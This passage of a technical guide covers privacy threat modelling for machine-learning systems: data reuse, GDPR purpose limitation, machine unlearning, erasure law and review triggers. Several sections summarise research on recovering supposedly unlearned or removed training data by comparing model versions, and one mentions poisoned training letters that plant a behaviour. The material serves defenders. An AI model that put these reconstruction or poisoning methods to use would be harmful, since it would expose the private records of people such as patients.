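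Public data can also create unwanted access in a new context, because it may contain working passwords and keys. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that Truffle Security scanned 400 terabytes of December 2024 data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The company tried each password or key it found, and 11,908 still worked. These were spread over 2.76 million pages, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

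The article's title overstates its evidence. Truffle Security searched Common Crawl, not DeepSeek's own training set, and did not show that any model could recite a working key. Developers may also have filtered out some of the pages. But the website owners had put the keys in their pages to make a feature work, and probably did not expect them to end up in training data. Unlike a diagnosis, a key can be cancelled by its owner, which makes every copy useless. Truffle Security helped companies replace or cancel several thousand keys.

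### New tools, memory and outgoing channels

Liao and colleagues distinguish four ways of using a generative model: directly, after fine-tuning, inside an application, and as an agent with outside tools. An organisation can turn an application into an agent without changing the model's weights, but the agent can do more with the same information.

A new source or channel can add several flows. If an assistant reads three data sources and answers only on screen, there are three flows, one from each source. Adding a calendar as a source and email as a channel gives four sources and two channels, or eight flows. The analyst should go through the five parameters for each new flow. Email needs particular attention because an unsuitable answer on a doctor's screen becomes a disclosure once the assistant sends it to someone else.

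Memory lets information move between conversations. A doctor might discuss Alice's case with the assistant in the morning, then ask it in the afternoon to write a talk for students. If the assistant remembers the earlier conversation, Alice's details could appear in the talk. The permission gate would not prevent this, because it only controls which documents the model receives. Keeping a separate memory for each patient and purpose would reduce the risk.

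ETSI's standard requires organisations to assess the risk of any permissions an AI system has on other systems and to grant only those it needs to function (provision 5.1.2-6). A team should apply this to the system's new purpose. For example, an assistant that helps doctors may need to search every ward's letters, but it does not need that access if it is moved to helping patients.

### Passing a model to a partner or merging it

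Giving a partner the weights carries more risk than letting it send queries, because the hospital's login system, query limits, filters and logs no longer apply. The partner can query the model without limit, fine-tune it to recover partly forgotten records, or pass the model on to others. The hospital should therefore add the weights to its list of what outsiders hold.

Merging two models combines their restrictions. If one was trained on a hospital's letters and the other on an insurer's claims, only someone entitled to read both datasets should query the merged model, unless tests give good reason to relax this rule. Each organisation may have approved its own model for its own staff, but neither approval covers the merged model.

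ETSI's provision 5.5.1-1 requires developers and operators to involve the data custodians, who control permissions for the data, before transferring or sharing ownership of training data or a model. It also requires secure disposal of these assets. The provision is sensible for a complete handover but does not explain how it should work when both organisations keep a copy. The contract should therefore state who may use the partner's copy, for what, and whether the partner may fine-tune or merge it.

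### When a provider changes its terms

Sometimes only the transmission principle changes. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced new terms for its consumer accounts. It had not normally trained on these users' conversations, but now asked them to choose whether it could train on new and resumed chats, with the setting on by default. If they agreed, it would keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to its business services.

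Suppose a doctor uses a personal account to tidy up letters. If the provider changes its terms, the letters could become training data even though the doctor, the letters and the software stay the same. The hospital's contract for business accounts would not help, because the doctor is using a personal one. For every service that receives data, an analyst should record the account type and the date of the terms, and ask someone to watch for changes.

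ETSI's provision 5.3.1-1 requires operators to tell users how their data will be used, including whether it will be used for retraining. The notice helps the doctor who types the letter, but Alice is not a user of the service and may never see it.

### Purpose limitation and sensitivity

In the European Union, data protection law limits reuse directly. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. This rule is called purpose limitation. If the person has not consented to the new purpose and no specific law allows it, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to consider:

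- any link between the old and new purposes;
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, especially if it concerns health or another sensitive subject;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

These factors resemble the five parameters, so the table for Alice's letter is a good starting point. Showing Alice her own letter is closely linked to her care, so it is probably compatible. Using the letter to predict what she will cost an insurer is probably incompatible, because the link is much weaker and the use could harm her. Even a compatible use of health data needs a separate legal justification under Article 9.

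ETSI's provision 5.1.2-5 sets a different test, which requires data custodians to ensure that a system's intended use is appropriate to the sensitivity of its training data and to the controls that protect that data. A well-secured model for the insurer might pass this test and still violate purpose limitation, so a team needs to check both.

The ETSI provision also lacks a scale of sensitivity and mentions only data that a system was trained on, so it may not cover letters used for retrieval. It gives the duty to data custodians, but another provision requires developers to include custodians in early discussions only if the custodians belong to the same organisation. If the hospital supplies letters to an outside developer, the developer might offer the model to new customers without anyone asking the hospital first. The hospital can deal with this by requiring its written approval for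 each new group of users.

### Do purpose limits block valuable reuse?

Critics of strict purpose limits argue that nobody can predict every good use of data when they collect it. A hospital that stored letters to support treatment may later find that they could reveal a dangerous side effect of a drug. Asking every patient to agree to the new use would be slow and expensive, and the results would be less reliable if those who replied differed from those who didn't.

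This is a serious objection to a rule that allows data to be used only for its original purpose, but the GDPR requires only that the new purpose be compatible with the original one. It also treats scientific research as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place. The European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, goes further by allowing approved applicants to train algorithms on health records inside secure systems from 2029, when most of its rules on reuse are due to apply. It prohibits using the records to set a person's insurance premiums.

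Contextual integrity also allows some reuse. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means stopping information from moving, and regards useful flows as consistent with privacy if they are appropriate. The study of side effects could meet that condition if researchers worked inside the hospital's systems and published only overall results.

The objection still has some merit because compatibility is a matter of judgement. A cautious hospital may refuse a worthwhile study because it cannot be sure of the answer, and patients then lose the study's benefits. The hospital can partly address this by approving a narrower version of the new use, with fewer letters, a small group of named users and an end date, and reassessing it before allowing anything wider.

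## Withdrawing data that models have already learned

An organisation sometimes has to undo a use of data that it once approved. A ward may discover that someone planted false letters, a regulator may find that the hospital had no right to train on a batch of letters, or Alice may ask the hospital to erase hers. The hospital can delete the files quickly, but removing what a model learned from them is much harder and can itself help someone reconstruct a deleted letter.

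### From the request to the remedy

The procedure is similar whatever the reason for the withdrawal:

1. Find every affected artefact. Follow the lineage graph forward from the record, and look for duplicates and paraphrases as well as exact copies.
2. Stop further use. Pause any training run that would read the record, remove it from retrieval stores and test sets, and ask recipients to do the same. If a model recites the record, suspend the model or limit who can query it.
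3. Choose a remedy for each artefact. Deletion is enough for files, embeddings and logs, but model weights need one of the remedies described below.
4. Verify each remedy, and record anything that the team could not reach.

Version 2 of the drafting model was built from version 1 and a chat log, so the developer has to clean the log and retrain version 1 without Alice's letter before rebuilding version 2.

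To remove a behaviour caused by poisoned data, the team needs to find nearly all the planted letters. If it finds 200 of 500, the remaining 300 are still more than the 250 or so that were enough to plant a behaviour in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The team should keep a sealed copy of the planted letters for testing. After an erasure request, it should keep only an identifier for the letter, so that nobody restores it from a backup by mistake.

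Bellemans and colleagues point out that the available remedies also depend on whether an organisation controls the training data, the weights or only the prompts. A hospital that rents a model can delete its own documents, but only the supplier can retrain the model. Before the hospital sends any letters, its contract should therefore cover withdrawal.

### What counts as removal

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) compares the result with a model trained without that data. Exact unlearning produces the same distribution of models as training from scratch without the removed data. The definition refers to a distribution because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can give different weights. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to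 differ by up to a stated amount.

Many methods that developers call unlearning do not attempt this. An output filter, for example, leaves the weights unchanged. Training a model to refuse questions about Alice changes its behaviour, but may not remove what it learned from her letter.

| Remedy | Strength | Main cost | Available proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining without the record | Removes its influence from the new weights | A complete training run, repeated for any models built on the old one | A signed list of the training data and a log of the run |
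| Retraining only the affected parts | The same, if the developer kept the parts separate from the start | Less computing for a few requests, but often lower accuracy | The same, plus a record of which part held the data |
| Approximate unlearning | Uncertain, and often reversible | Much less computing than retraining | Test results only |
| Output filter | Blocks some answers | Regular maintenance | Tests of the questions that someone thought to ask |
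| Retiring the model | Ends its use, and removes the weights if everyone destroys their copies | Loss of the service | Confirmation of deletion from each known holder |

The hospital has no way to recall copies of a model that it has already released. It can ask a research partner to delete the model, and a contract may require the partner to do so, but the hospital cannot be sure that no copy remains. If it published the weights, it may not know whom to ask. The letter therefore stays on the list of what outsiders hold, and the hospital should tell Alice what it could not recover.

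### Retraining only the affected part

SISA is the best-known way to make exact unlearning cheaper. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, and Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Machine Unlearning*. With 40,000 letters, it could work as follows:

1. *Sharding*: the developer divides the letters at random into 20 shards of 2,000.
2. *Isolation*: the developer trains a separate model on each shard, and the models share nothing.
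3. *Slicing*: each shard has 50 slices of 40 letters. The developer trains on the first slice and saves the model, then adds the second slice, continues training and saves again, and so on.
4. *Aggregation*: when someone uses the system, software combines the 20 models' answers, for instance by majority vote.

Suppose Alice's letter is in slice 30 of shard 7. The developer deletes the letter and retrains that shard's model from the version saved after slice 29. The other 19 models were not trained on the letter. The developer must also destroy the old versions saved from slice 30 onwards, because they were trained on it.

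If people withdraw *K* letters at once and there are *S* shards, the average number of shards affected is

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*)

This assumes that the developer placed each letter at random and did not move it afterwards. The table does not account for slicing, which on average makes retraining one shard at most about 1.5 times as fast.

| Letters withdrawn together | Shards affected, on average | Letters to train on again |
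|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | About 2,000 |
| 10 | 8.0 | About 16,000 |
| 50 | 18.5 | About 36,900 |
| 100 | 19.9 | About 39,700 |

A few dozen requests are therefore enough to lose most of the benefit. The developer can reduce the number of shards each request affects by keeping each patient's letters together. Withdrawing Alice's five letters would then affect only one shard, compared with 4.5 on average if they were scattered at random. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping records that people are likely to withdraw, although they warn that this could make the model less fair to some groups.

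Their experiments used 20 shards and 50 slices. Retraining was 4.63 times as fast for shopping records after eight requests, and 2.45 times as fast for pictures of house numbers after 18. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 categories of photographs, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast after 39 requests, and the share of photographs with the right category among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

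### Why sharding suits large language models poorly

The ImageNet result suggests that a large language model could have similar problems, because it needs a great deal of varied text and each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of it. Running 20 full-sized models for every word of an answer would also be expensive, and saving each one after every slice would mean storing 1,000 sets of weights. Information about one person may appear in many documents, so a single deletion request could affect several shards. A provider with many users could easily receive enough requests to affect every shard.

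Sharding is more practical for fine-tuning. When Bourtoule and colleagues started from a model already trained on public images and divided only the new data into ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point. Newer methods for language models similarly keep the main model fixed and divide the private data among small sets of extra weights or separate prompts. The hospital could do this with its letters, as long as the main model had never trained on them.

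Another approach is to record a training run in enough detail to repeat it without the withdrawn records. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes software that saves the order of the data, the random numbers and the other settings. When a record is withdrawn, the software goes back to a checkpoint from before the model first used it and repeats the training from there, with a blank in place of the record. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion weights, with 5% of the examples removed, every weight was identical to its counterpart from a separate run of the same procedure.

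This works only if the developer recorded the original run. The experiments used a single processor. Replaying the run can also take a lot of compute. If ten withdrawn letters are scattered at random through a single pass over the training data, the earliest is on average about 9% of the way through, so the developer has to replay about 91% of the run.

### Approximate unlearning is often reversible

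Approximate methods usually briefly train the existing model to make the unwanted text less probable, and many also train it on other data to protect its general ability. The model may then appear in standard tests to have forgotten the text when it has only become less likely to produce it.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested several unlearning methods on a model with 6 billion weights. One method lowered accuracy on the removed text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on its settings. A single round of fine-tuning on the same text raised accuracy to about 77%. Fine-tuning could also teach the text to a model that had never seen it, so this recovery is only limited evidence that the model had retained the text. The paper also found that training on unrelated data could restore performance, though more slowly, which is harder to explain by new learning.

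With some settings, repeated requests also made the model permanently lose ability on both the text it was supposed to forget and the text it was supposed to keep. The researchers found one case in which targeted forgetting seemed irreversible and did no wider damage, but they describe this as exceptionally hard to achieve.

Ordinary compression, which rounds a model's weights to fewer digits, can also undo unlearning. In an example from *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), unlearning changes each weight by about 0.000001, but the rounding step is about 0.00084, so most of the changes disappear. Estimates of how much unlearned information returns vary widely. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery of more than 80% in some settings, whereas *Forgetting That Sticks* found some recovery with every method of this type, but only 0.06 to 0.07 on its measure.

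Newer methods withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that compression did not consistently restore the removed information. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), word-for-word recall of removed news articles stayed below 6 out of 100 after compression, but a score for knowledge of their contents rose by 9 points to 29.

A model may still retain data after unlearning, even if compressing the model does not make that data recoverable. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recovery depended much more on how a tester generates answers than on compression. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that information about removed data can still be read from a model's internal activity. Approximate unlearning is therefore better treated as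 a temporary measure until the next full retraining, at least for sensitive records.

### Removal can expose the record

Withdrawing a record creates another pair of model versions for an adversary to compare. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) were the first to study this, in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*. They retrained classifiers without a chosen record and tested whether an attacker could tell that it had been removed. For one type of classifier, ordinary membership inference on the original model had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, while comparing the two versions gave 0.89. A successful attack also reveals that somebody wanted the record removed, which Alice might consider private.

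The same problem affects language models, even after full retraining. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker the first half of removed sentences from news articles and counted how often the attacker recovered the rest exactly. The old version of the model was already a serious leak on its own, and comparing it with the retrained version made the leak worse. With the smaller of two models, the attacker succeeded 0.4% of the time using only the retrained version, 10.1% using only the old version and 22.4% using both. With the larger model, Llama 2, the rates were 38.4% using only the old version and 43.8% using both.

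They repeated the test on invented medical records, assuming the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The success rate was 14% with the old model and 21% with both models.

Approximate unlearning can expose removed text more than retraining does because its changes to the model are concentrated on that text. *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that needs the model's weights from before and after the removal but no prior knowledge of the text. When developers removed eight texts at a time from a version of Llama 2, the attack reconstructed between 90% and 96% of them exactly. In a separate test on a much smaller model, it recovered 51% after approximate unlearning and 5% after full retraining. Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining, but it may do more harm than good if an adversary has both versions of the model.

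These models had made several passes through a small dataset, so the rates would probably be lower for a letter that a model saw once in pre-training. Outsiders may also never have both versions. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that compliance rules typically require a developer to take the old model offline at once. This is a good rule for a hosted service, but it doesn't remove anything that outsiders have already saved. Developers also keep old versions for rollback and audits. After an erasure request, the hospital should destroy the versions that learned from the letter, or tightly restrict any it has a legal reason to keep.

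The defences have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues prevented their attack on classifiers in two ways: showing users only the final answer, without probabilities, and using differential privacy. Wu and colleagues found that enough random noise reduced the leak from their language model, but the model then performed little better than before fine-tuning. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed made only a slight difference.

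Differential privacy works best if the developer uses it from the first training run. But Bourtoule and colleagues explain that each record still has some influence on the model, so differential privacy is not a substitute for deletion.

### Checking that the removal worked

The right way to test whether a model has forgotten withdrawn text is to compare it with a model that was never trained on that text. A low score on questions about the text is not enough evidence. Yoon, Jun and No point out that a model trained without the text may still answer some of the questions correctly, while one that refuses every question gets a perfect score for forgetting.

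For a large model, training that comparison may take as much compute as the full retraining the team hoped to avoid. The team can use less compute by testing with the invented marker letters from the leakage tests. It withdraws some of the markers along with Alice's letter, then checks whether the model responds to them as it does to the control markers it never trained on. It should repeat the check after compressing the model and after briefly fine-tuning it on other data, and compare the old and new versions as an adversary would. The result shows how well the method works on similar letters, but does not prove that it worked on Alice's.

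The weights cannot prove that the letter was left out of training, because different training data can sometimes produce the same weights. Evidence has to come from records of the process: the list of training data without the letter, the list's hash, the log of the run and the name of whoever checked them.

*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes a statistical test that a provider could offer as evidence that it acted on a removal request. The test measures whether the old and new models differ more on the data requested for removal than on the data the provider kept. The paper evaluates 11 approximate removal methods on whether they produce this evidence, forget the data, retain the model's abilities and resist leakage. None met all four criteria, and ten failed to retain the model's abilities.

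The paper's own addition improved most of the scores, but the original model, which learned from the withdrawn data, still drafts the answers. Software then rejects any draft that seems to draw on that data. This may control what users see, but the organisation still holds and uses the old weights, which is a drawback for erasure requests.

### Erasure requests in Europe

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain situations, such as when they withdraw the consent its use depended on or when an organisation has used it unlawfully. The organisation normally has one month to respond, or up to three for complex requests, so it may be unable to wait for an annual retraining.

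The right has exceptions. The hospital may have a legal duty to keep Alice's original letter as part of her medical record, but that duty would not normally cover the training copy. Article 19 requires the hospital to tell everyone who received the data that it has been erased, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Article 17 does not mention model weights, so how it applies to a trained model depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that trained models are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone obtaining personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The reconstruction experiments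 make this hard to show for a model fine-tuned on patients' letters, especially if old versions are in circulation.

The Opinion also covers models that a developer trained on personal data unlawfully:

- If the same organisation deploys the model and it still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
- If another organisation deploys it, that organisation should first make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully.
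- If the developer makes the model anonymous before deployment, the original breach should not affect its later use. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data, such as users' questions.

Regulators can impose fines and restrictions, or order an organisation to erase data it used unlawfully. If less drastic measures are not enough, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model.

In 2025, the French regulator, CNIL, recommended retraining the model in response to a valid request, unless this would be disproportionate. Where it would be, CNIL accepted robust output filters, preferably ones that apply general rules against revealing personal data rather than a list of people who have objected. An organisation may be able to meet its legal duty with a filter that removes nothing from the weights, so the threat model should record legal compliance and technical removal separately.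 In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) caution against treating unlearning as a general solution to policy problems.

### Model deletion orders and recent court decisions

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to delete models as well as data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company, required the deletion of facial recognition models developed with users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without parental consent. The 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell third parties to delete images and the algorithms developed from them. Because these cases settled, they did not test the limits of the FTC's power in court.

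Other US cases have not required developers to delete their models. In September 2025, a judge gave preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files but not its models.

European courts reached different conclusions in November 2025 about whether a model contains copies of its training material. The High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce in response to simple prompts. Both cases concerned copyright, and the evidence of memorisation differed, so neither settles the question for personal data. Both were first-instance rulings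 and may have been appealed.

A court may forbid deletion. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to remove. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. If the hospital received such an order, it would have to block its training and retrieval systems from using the affected logs, tell Alice why it could not yet erase them, and delete them once the order allowed.

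## Deciding when to reopen the threat model

An erasure request or a court order makes an organisation review its threat model, but most changes attract less attention. When a developer retrains a model or a sales team signs a partner, nobody thinks of it as a security event. A team that keeps a dynamic threat model therefore needs a list of changes that trigger a review and a rule for how much work each one requires.

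This section's hypothetical example follows one dataset through a year. A broadband company has 400,000 conversations between customers and support staff. In January, it fine-tunes a model on them to suggest replies for the 300 staff who answer customers. It downloaded the base model, so it controls the weights, and it runs everything on its own servers. In April, it starts retraining the model every quarter. In July, it opens a chatbot to customers, and in October it connects a partner's AI agent that can send email.

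### Change triggers

Each trigger casts doubt on particular assumptions, so the team can usually redo part of the analysis and leave the rest alone.

| Change trigger | Assumption it may invalidate | Part to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New data source | The team knows everyone who can add to the data | Provenance, tampering and consent for the new records |
| Retraining | Earlier test results still describe the model | Leakage tests against the previous version, the privacy budget, and checks on the new batch |
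| New base model | The supplier made the model in the way the team recorded | Assumptions about the supplier, and every test of the model's behaviour |
| New user group | Everyone who can query the model may read what it learned | Information flows, permissions and leakage |
| New tool | The model can reach only the listed sources and channels | Each new flow, and the harm the model could do by acting |
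| New recipient | The list of what outsiders hold is complete | That list, the contract, and leakage in combination with earlier releases |
| New attack result | Known attacks fail against the model | Tests of every version that is in service or that outsiders hold |
| Withdrawal | The organisation may keep and use the record | The lineage graph, the remedy and access to old versions |

Triggers should be events that two people would recognise in the same way. For example, "any group that has not used the model before" is a better trigger than "a significant change in users", because people can disagree about which changes are significant.

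Someone also has to notice the events that should reopen the threat model. Training software can report a retraining run and the login system can report a new user group, but a new recipient of the data may appear only in a contract. New attacks come from outside the company, so it has to ask somebody to follow the research. ETSI's standard recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts (a model's standing instructions) and other configuration (provision 5.2.4-3). Comparing this log with the threat model every week or two would reveal changes that nobody reported.

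One event can set off several triggers. The partner's agent in October is a new user, a new tool and a new recipient, and the team should review all three together. Separate reviews could each miss that the agent can look up a customer's details and then email them to someone.

### Assumptions with an owner and an expiry date

Triggers work only if the team has written its assumptions down. Each one needs an owner who would know if it stopped being true, evidence that someone else could check, and a date on which the evidence becomes too old to rely on. These are the broadband company's assumptions in January:

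| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model only once | Head of machine learning | Project plan | 31 March |
| Only the 300 support staff can query the model | Support manager | Access list from 12 January | 12 July |
| A person checks every suggested reply before sending it | Support manager | A sample of 200 replies | 12 April |
| The model can only suggest text | Lead engineer | Configuration file | 12 July |
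| The privacy notice covers this use | Data protection officer | Written opinion | 12 January next year |

The review dates differ because some evidence goes out of date faster. Busy staff could stop reading the suggestions within weeks, so the assumption that they read them is due for review after three months. A legal opinion on an unchanged notice can last a year.

Expiry dates on assumptions help catch changes that triggers miss, such as a supplier updating a model or a manager adding users without telling the team. An expired assumption may still be true, but the team no longer has good evidence for it. A cautious rule is to score the affected threats as if the assumption were false until its owner renews it. This gives the owner a reason to act, because the scores may rise enough to block the next release.

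Assumptions about suppliers, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also ask analysts to justify, need the same treatment. "The supplier published the hash of this version, and our copy matches it" is evidence that someone could check, whereas "We trust the supplier" is not. The matching hash would support a narrower assumption, that nobody altered the file in transit.

### Threat models as versioned files

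A threat model in a slide deck is hard to compare with last year's. If the team keeps it as a text file in the version control system that stores its software, every edit has an author, a date and a reason. An auditor can also recover the threat model exactly as it stood on the day of a release. One entry might look like this:

```
threat model: support replies, version 4
covers: model 1.1, dataset hash 9f2c...

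assumption: only support staff can query the model
owner: support manager
evidence: access list, 12 January
expires: 12 July
fails if: new user group, new recipient
affects: extraction, version comparison
```

A release check is software that runs before a new version goes into service. With a file in this form, it can work as follows:

1. It reads the details of the planned release: the hashes of the model and dataset, the permitted user groups and the connected tools.
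2. It compares them with the details in the last approved threat model.
3. For each difference, it looks for a recorded review and the name of the person who approved it.
4. It looks for expired assumptions.
5. It blocks the release if a review is missing or an assumption has expired.

The company also needs a way to bypass the check in an emergency, such as when a security fix is urgent. A named manager could let a release go ahead without the check for three days, with an entry in the file. After that, the check would apply again.

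Software can check that somebody approved a change, but not whether their reasoning was sound. It also cannot detect changes that involve no release, such as a new contract or a newly published attack. The person who builds a release should not be able to approve its review, and the company should limit who can read the file, because it lists the system's weaknesses.

### What standards and official guidance require

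ETSI's standard has several rules about change, but only one requires new threat modelling.

| Change | What ETSI asks for | Strength | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or updated setting or configuration option | Threat modelling and risk management | Required | 5.1.3-1.1 |
| Model revised after user feedback or continuous learning | Repeated checks and cleaning of the data | Required | 5.2.1-4.1 |
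| Plan to use a released model | A fresh run of its evaluations | Required | 5.2.3-3 |
| Major system update | New security testing, as for a new model version | Recommended | 5.4.1-2 |

Read literally, provision 5.1.3-1.1 covers even trivial settings. It does not specify how much analysis each change needs, so a short recorded decision would arguably be enough for a minor change. The scope of the rule on major updates is less clear because the standard does not define "major". A team could reasonably treat any change to the weights as major, including every quarterly retraining.

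The NSA guidance has no such threshold. It calls for fresh validation whenever there is new data or feedback, so the company would have to test every retrained version. But the July chatbot could use the same model as before, with no new data in it. The guidance's broader recommendation to assess data security risks continuously while a system is in use applies to changes of that kind.

CEN-CENELEC is drafting a more detailed European standard, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), which sets out cybersecurity specifications for AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Its chapter on verification and testing has a clause called "Life cycle triggers", and another chapter covers how to document threats, vulnerabilities and risks.

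The draft also defines configuration, which ETSI's standard leaves undefined. The definition covers "parameters, system prompts, execution settings, and integration settings" that influence a model's behaviour. Connecting the partner's agent would clearly count. Retraining might too, since a note in the draft allows "model parameters" to include weights. The definition does not govern ETSI's standard, but a team could adopt it so that provision 5.1.3-1.1 also covers retraining that leaves settings unchanged.

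CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for prEN 18282, opened the draft for comment in May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition, took public comments until 15 July. The listed publication date is 12 January 2027. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the usual final vote if the response at this stage is positive, and the comments are then held for the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, its first edition may closely resemble the draft and a revision could follow fairly soon.

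Publishing the standard would not be enough to give it legal force. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that systems are presumed to comply with the Act only if they follow harmonised standards, which the EU lists in its Official Journal. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by then. The Act's high-risk rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

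A support chatbot is probably not high-risk, but the draft can also be applied to systems that aren't. The draft focuses on attacks by unauthorised third parties and leaves data governance to other standards. A company could therefore follow the draft carefully and still miss a use of the conversations that its customers never agreed to.

### How many changes go unreviewed

If a system changes *c* times a year and the team reviews it every *T* years, the average number of unreviewed changes is

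*cT*/2

The number of changes waiting for review is zero just after a review and rises to *cT* just before the next one, so if the changes are evenly spread, the average is *cT*/2. With 24 changes a year and an annual review, an average of 12 changes are waiting.

| Time between reviews | Average number unreviewed | Number just before a review | Pairs of unreviewed changes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
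| One year | 12 | 24 | 276 |
| Six months | 6 | 12 | 66 |
| Three months | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| One month | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last column matters because two changes can be harmless separately and dangerous together. With *n* unreviewed changes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 24 changes make 276 pairs. In most pairs the two changes will be unrelated, but a reviewer who faces all 276 at once is unlikely to find the few that are related.

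If a trigger leads to a review within a week, the average falls to 24 × 7/365, or about 0.5. Triggers will miss some changes, however, and these wait for the next scheduled review. If triggers catch a share *p* of the changes, the average number still waiting for the scheduled review is

*c*(1 − *p*)*T*/2

If 24 changes are spread evenly over a year, triggers catch 80% of them, and the team schedules one review a year, an average of 2.4 missed changes will be awaiting review at any time. Scheduling a review every six months would reduce that to 1.2, and so would catching 90% of changes. Because even good triggers miss some changes, a team should keep some scheduled reviews.

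The formula adds one to the total for every change, whether it is a new server or a public launch, so the result measures delay rather than risk.

### Keeping the workload manageable

Giving every change a full review exhausts people. A team that has to hold a meeting about every change will start approving changes without thinking, and the reviews will then give false reassurance. Triage, a quick decision about how much work a change needs, avoids most of this problem.

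| Decision | When to choose it | Example | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Every assumption still holds, and nobody gains data, access or influence | Replacing a server with an identical one | One line giving the reason |
| Partial review | An assumption fails, but the effects are limited to a few threats | Retraining on another quarter's conversations | Rescore those threats and any that depend on them |
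| Full review | The purpose, audience or base model changes, or the model gains the ability to act | Opening the chatbot to customers | Go through all four threat modelling questions again |

Suppose a full review takes five working days, a partial review takes one, and deciding that no action is needed takes 15 minutes. Fully reviewing all 24 changes would take 120 working days a year. If two changes need a full review, seven need a partial one and 15 need no action, the total is about 17.5 days, or 22.5 with an additional annual full review. The real figures will vary, but matching the review to the change saves a lot of time as long as most changes are minor.

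During triage, people who want to release a change have a reason to call it minor, so someone outside the product team should check a random sample of the "no action" decisions. If the person doing triage can't tell whether an assumption still holds, the change should get at least a partial review.

Small changes can also add up. Ten increases in the maximum answer length may each look trivial, but together they could let a user extract whole conversations instead of fragments. The annual review should therefore compare the system with its state a year earlier, as well as with the previous version.

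### Choosing a mitigation after rescoring

A higher score shows that the team should do something but does not show what. In the September 2026 paper on mitigations mentioned earlier, Bellemans and colleagues argue that researchers have plenty of lists of privacy threats and plenty of lists of protections, but little guidance on matching one to the other. They make recommendations for future selection methods, which an analyst can adapt into a procedure:

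1. Identify the cause of the threat, not just its category.
2. Discard any protection that the organisation cannot apply.
3. Write down what each remaining protection assumes.
4. Rank these protections by how much they reduce the risk, what they cost and how much they reduce the model's usefulness.
5. If none is adequate, record that openly.

The cause matters because the same symptom can need different remedies. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she missed a payment. It may have retrieved another customer's record, recited a conversation from its training data or made the claim up. Better permissions would fix the first problem and changing the training data would fix the second, but neither would stop the model from making up claims.

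Bellemans and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a company's chatbot invents a statement about an employee. The usual privacy remedy is to let people correct or erase their records. But this statement has no record to correct, and the model may produce a similar one the next day. A form for requesting corrections would formally meet the requirement without fixing the problem.

Discarding impractical options before ranking them saves time. For example, a company that rents a model cannot add differential privacy to the model's training, but may be able to filter answers or control which documents the model receives.

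The paper describes an older selection method in which an organisation first tries to collect less data, then to separate it, make it less detailed and finally hide it. This order works reasonably well for data that the organisation has collected, but it is little help with invented statements, because there was nothing to collect.

After choosing a protection, the team should rescore the whole register. Bellemans and colleagues cite a study of robotaxis which found that existing methods for choosing protections treat each threat separately, although a protection can create new threats. For example, if the broadband company records every question to detect attacks, it creates another store of private conversations.

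In their position paper, Bellemans and colleagues leave building and testing a full method to future work. Their recommendations concern privacy, so using them for tampering goes beyond their original scope. But each step of the procedure produces a written reason that others can challenge, which is better than picking a familiar control from a list.

### January: the static risk register

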